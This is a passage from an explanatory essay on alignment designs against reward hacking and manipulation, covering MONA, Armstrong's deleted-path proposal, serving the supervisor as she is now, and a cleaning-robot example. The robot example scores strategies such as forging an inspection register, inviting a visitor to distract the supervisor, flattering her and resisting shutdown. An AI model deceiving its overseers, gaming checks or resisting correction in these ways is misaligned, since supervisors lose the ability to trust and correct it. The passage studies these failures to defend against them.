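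MONA also gives up some good plans. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where one of its moves baffled top players until they saw how well it worked. A supervisor who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of January 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They recommended adopting MONA sooner where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model may still carry out a long plan for some other reason.

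### Deleting the path through the person

Demski attributes to Armstrong another proposal, to remove the manipulative causal paths from the agent's model of the world before it makes a decision. The robot would then plan as if nothing it said could change what the supervisor wants, so it would expect to gain nothing from trying.

A designer has to know which paths are manipulative before deleting them, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to define manipulation. Demski raises two further objections that would apply even if they did.

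Once the path is removed, the agent needs a fixed idea of what the person wants, which it has to get from its prior beliefs. Demski considers the extreme case of people who adopt whatever values the AI suggests. If the AI believed beforehand that it had a 70 per cent chance of persuading them to value gardens and a 30 per cent chance of persuading them to value music, it would serve both values in those proportions, which depend entirely on what it expected itself to say.

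The altered model can also make false predictions. Demski describes an AI that must not manipulate Sally, who created it. Ben is in the same room, hears the same messages, and is just as easy to influence. The AI models Ben accurately but treats Sally as immune to its influence, so it may plan for them to react differently when they will react alike. Suppose it needs Ben to stay late and move furniture while Sally goes home to meet an electrician. It gives a stirring speech about the furniture, which it expects to affect only Ben. Both stay, so nobody lets the electrician in.

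The speech also manipulated Sally, although the AI didn't aim to. An agent can't deliberately avoid influencing a person if it has no way to represent that influence. Demski still considers this the best proposal he has seen for optimising without manipulation, and his objections come from reasoning about the design, not from test results.

### Serving the person as she is now

Demski has also considered an agent that always helps its supervisor as she is now, or as she was a moment ago, so that its actions cannot change the version of her it is helping. This agent gains nothing by making her easier to please tomorrow, because it judges today's plans by what she wants today. It would manipulate her only if that served her present wishes, or if it had misread them.

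The agent's goal changes whenever the person it serves changes hers, so it may undo its own earlier work. Demski replies that the agent is only as inconsistent as she is. A reader objected that the same inconsistency could do far more damage in a much more capable agent. Designers could avoid the inconsistency by having the agent pursue what she wanted when she switched it on. But the agent might then manipulate her later, or stop her from shutting it down, to achieve what she used to want.

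Serving the supervisor as they are now also does not protect against influence that has already happened. If the robot's pleasant manner has led the supervisor to tolerate a 52-point gap between the register and the log, the robot will serve a supervisor who tolerates that gap.

The design also fails if the agent can influence the judgement it is supposed to follow. Demski's extreme example is time travel, which would let an agent alter the person before the point at which their judgement counts. In his less exotic example, an agent does whatever an idealised version of a person would tell it to do. If that idealised person reasons about the agent in enough detail, the agent's choices affect the instructions, and it can learn to manipulate them.

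### The cleaning robot without the incentive

Suppose the robot faces the earlier penalty of 1,000 points. Forging the register is then worth −890 points under a normal inspection and 45 points if a visitor distracts the supervisor. The robot can invite a visitor in the morning and forge the register in the evening, just before the supervisor inspects.

With only the penalty in place, the robot sends the invitation, because forging the register will then be worth more than the 10 points it earns for an honest day.

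A robot that scores plans with its present reward function counts the messes it expects to remove and ignores what the register will show. Forging the register is therefore worth 0 however often forgeries are detected, so the supervisor doesn't need to catch a minimum share of them. The robot can still tip over a bin and clean up the mess, because its present reward function rewards that.

If the designers leave the penalty button in the reward function, the robot still won't forge the register, but a press still subtracts 1,000 points, so the robot can still gain by flattering the supervisor to prevent false accusations. The designers can instead remove the button and let the supervisor correct the robot by editing its reward function. They then need an agent that doesn't resist such edits.

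Now suppose the robot is trained with MONA, with the morning and the evening as separate steps and the same penalty in the evening. Inviting a visitor earns only the supervisor's approval of the invitation, and she gives little approval to an invitation with no purpose she can see. No visitor comes, the inspection is normal, and the robot leaves the register alone. The penalty that failed against a plan made over a whole day is now large enough, because the robot has no reason to weaken the inspection in advance.

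| | Penalty alone | Present reward function, without the button | MONA with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging under a normal inspection | −890 | 0 | −890 |
| Inviting a visitor in order to forge later | 45 | 0 | No credit for the later forgery |
| Forging when a visitor happens to come | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Convincing her for good that it never tampers, if 2% of honest days bring a false accusation | 20 every day | 0 | 20 that evening only |

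The MONA robot will still forge the register if a visitor turns up by chance in the evening, much as the approval-trained agents in REALab used a block that happened to be within reach. It will also start inviting visitors again if the designers treat the whole day as one step, because the invitation and the forgery are then part of a single action worth 45 points. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step the supervisor can evaluate accurately, which for this robot is shorter than a day.

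Designers who combine MONA with a penalty must also be careful about when the penalty applies. Suppose the supervisor discovers on Friday that the robot invited a visitor on Monday to distract her. If she presses the button and the training program applies the penalty to Monday's invitation, the reward for that invitation depends on what she believes on Friday. The robot then gains by managing her beliefs all week. She can avoid this by leaving Monday's score unchanged and giving such invitations less approval in future, but the robot then keeps the reward it received on Monday.
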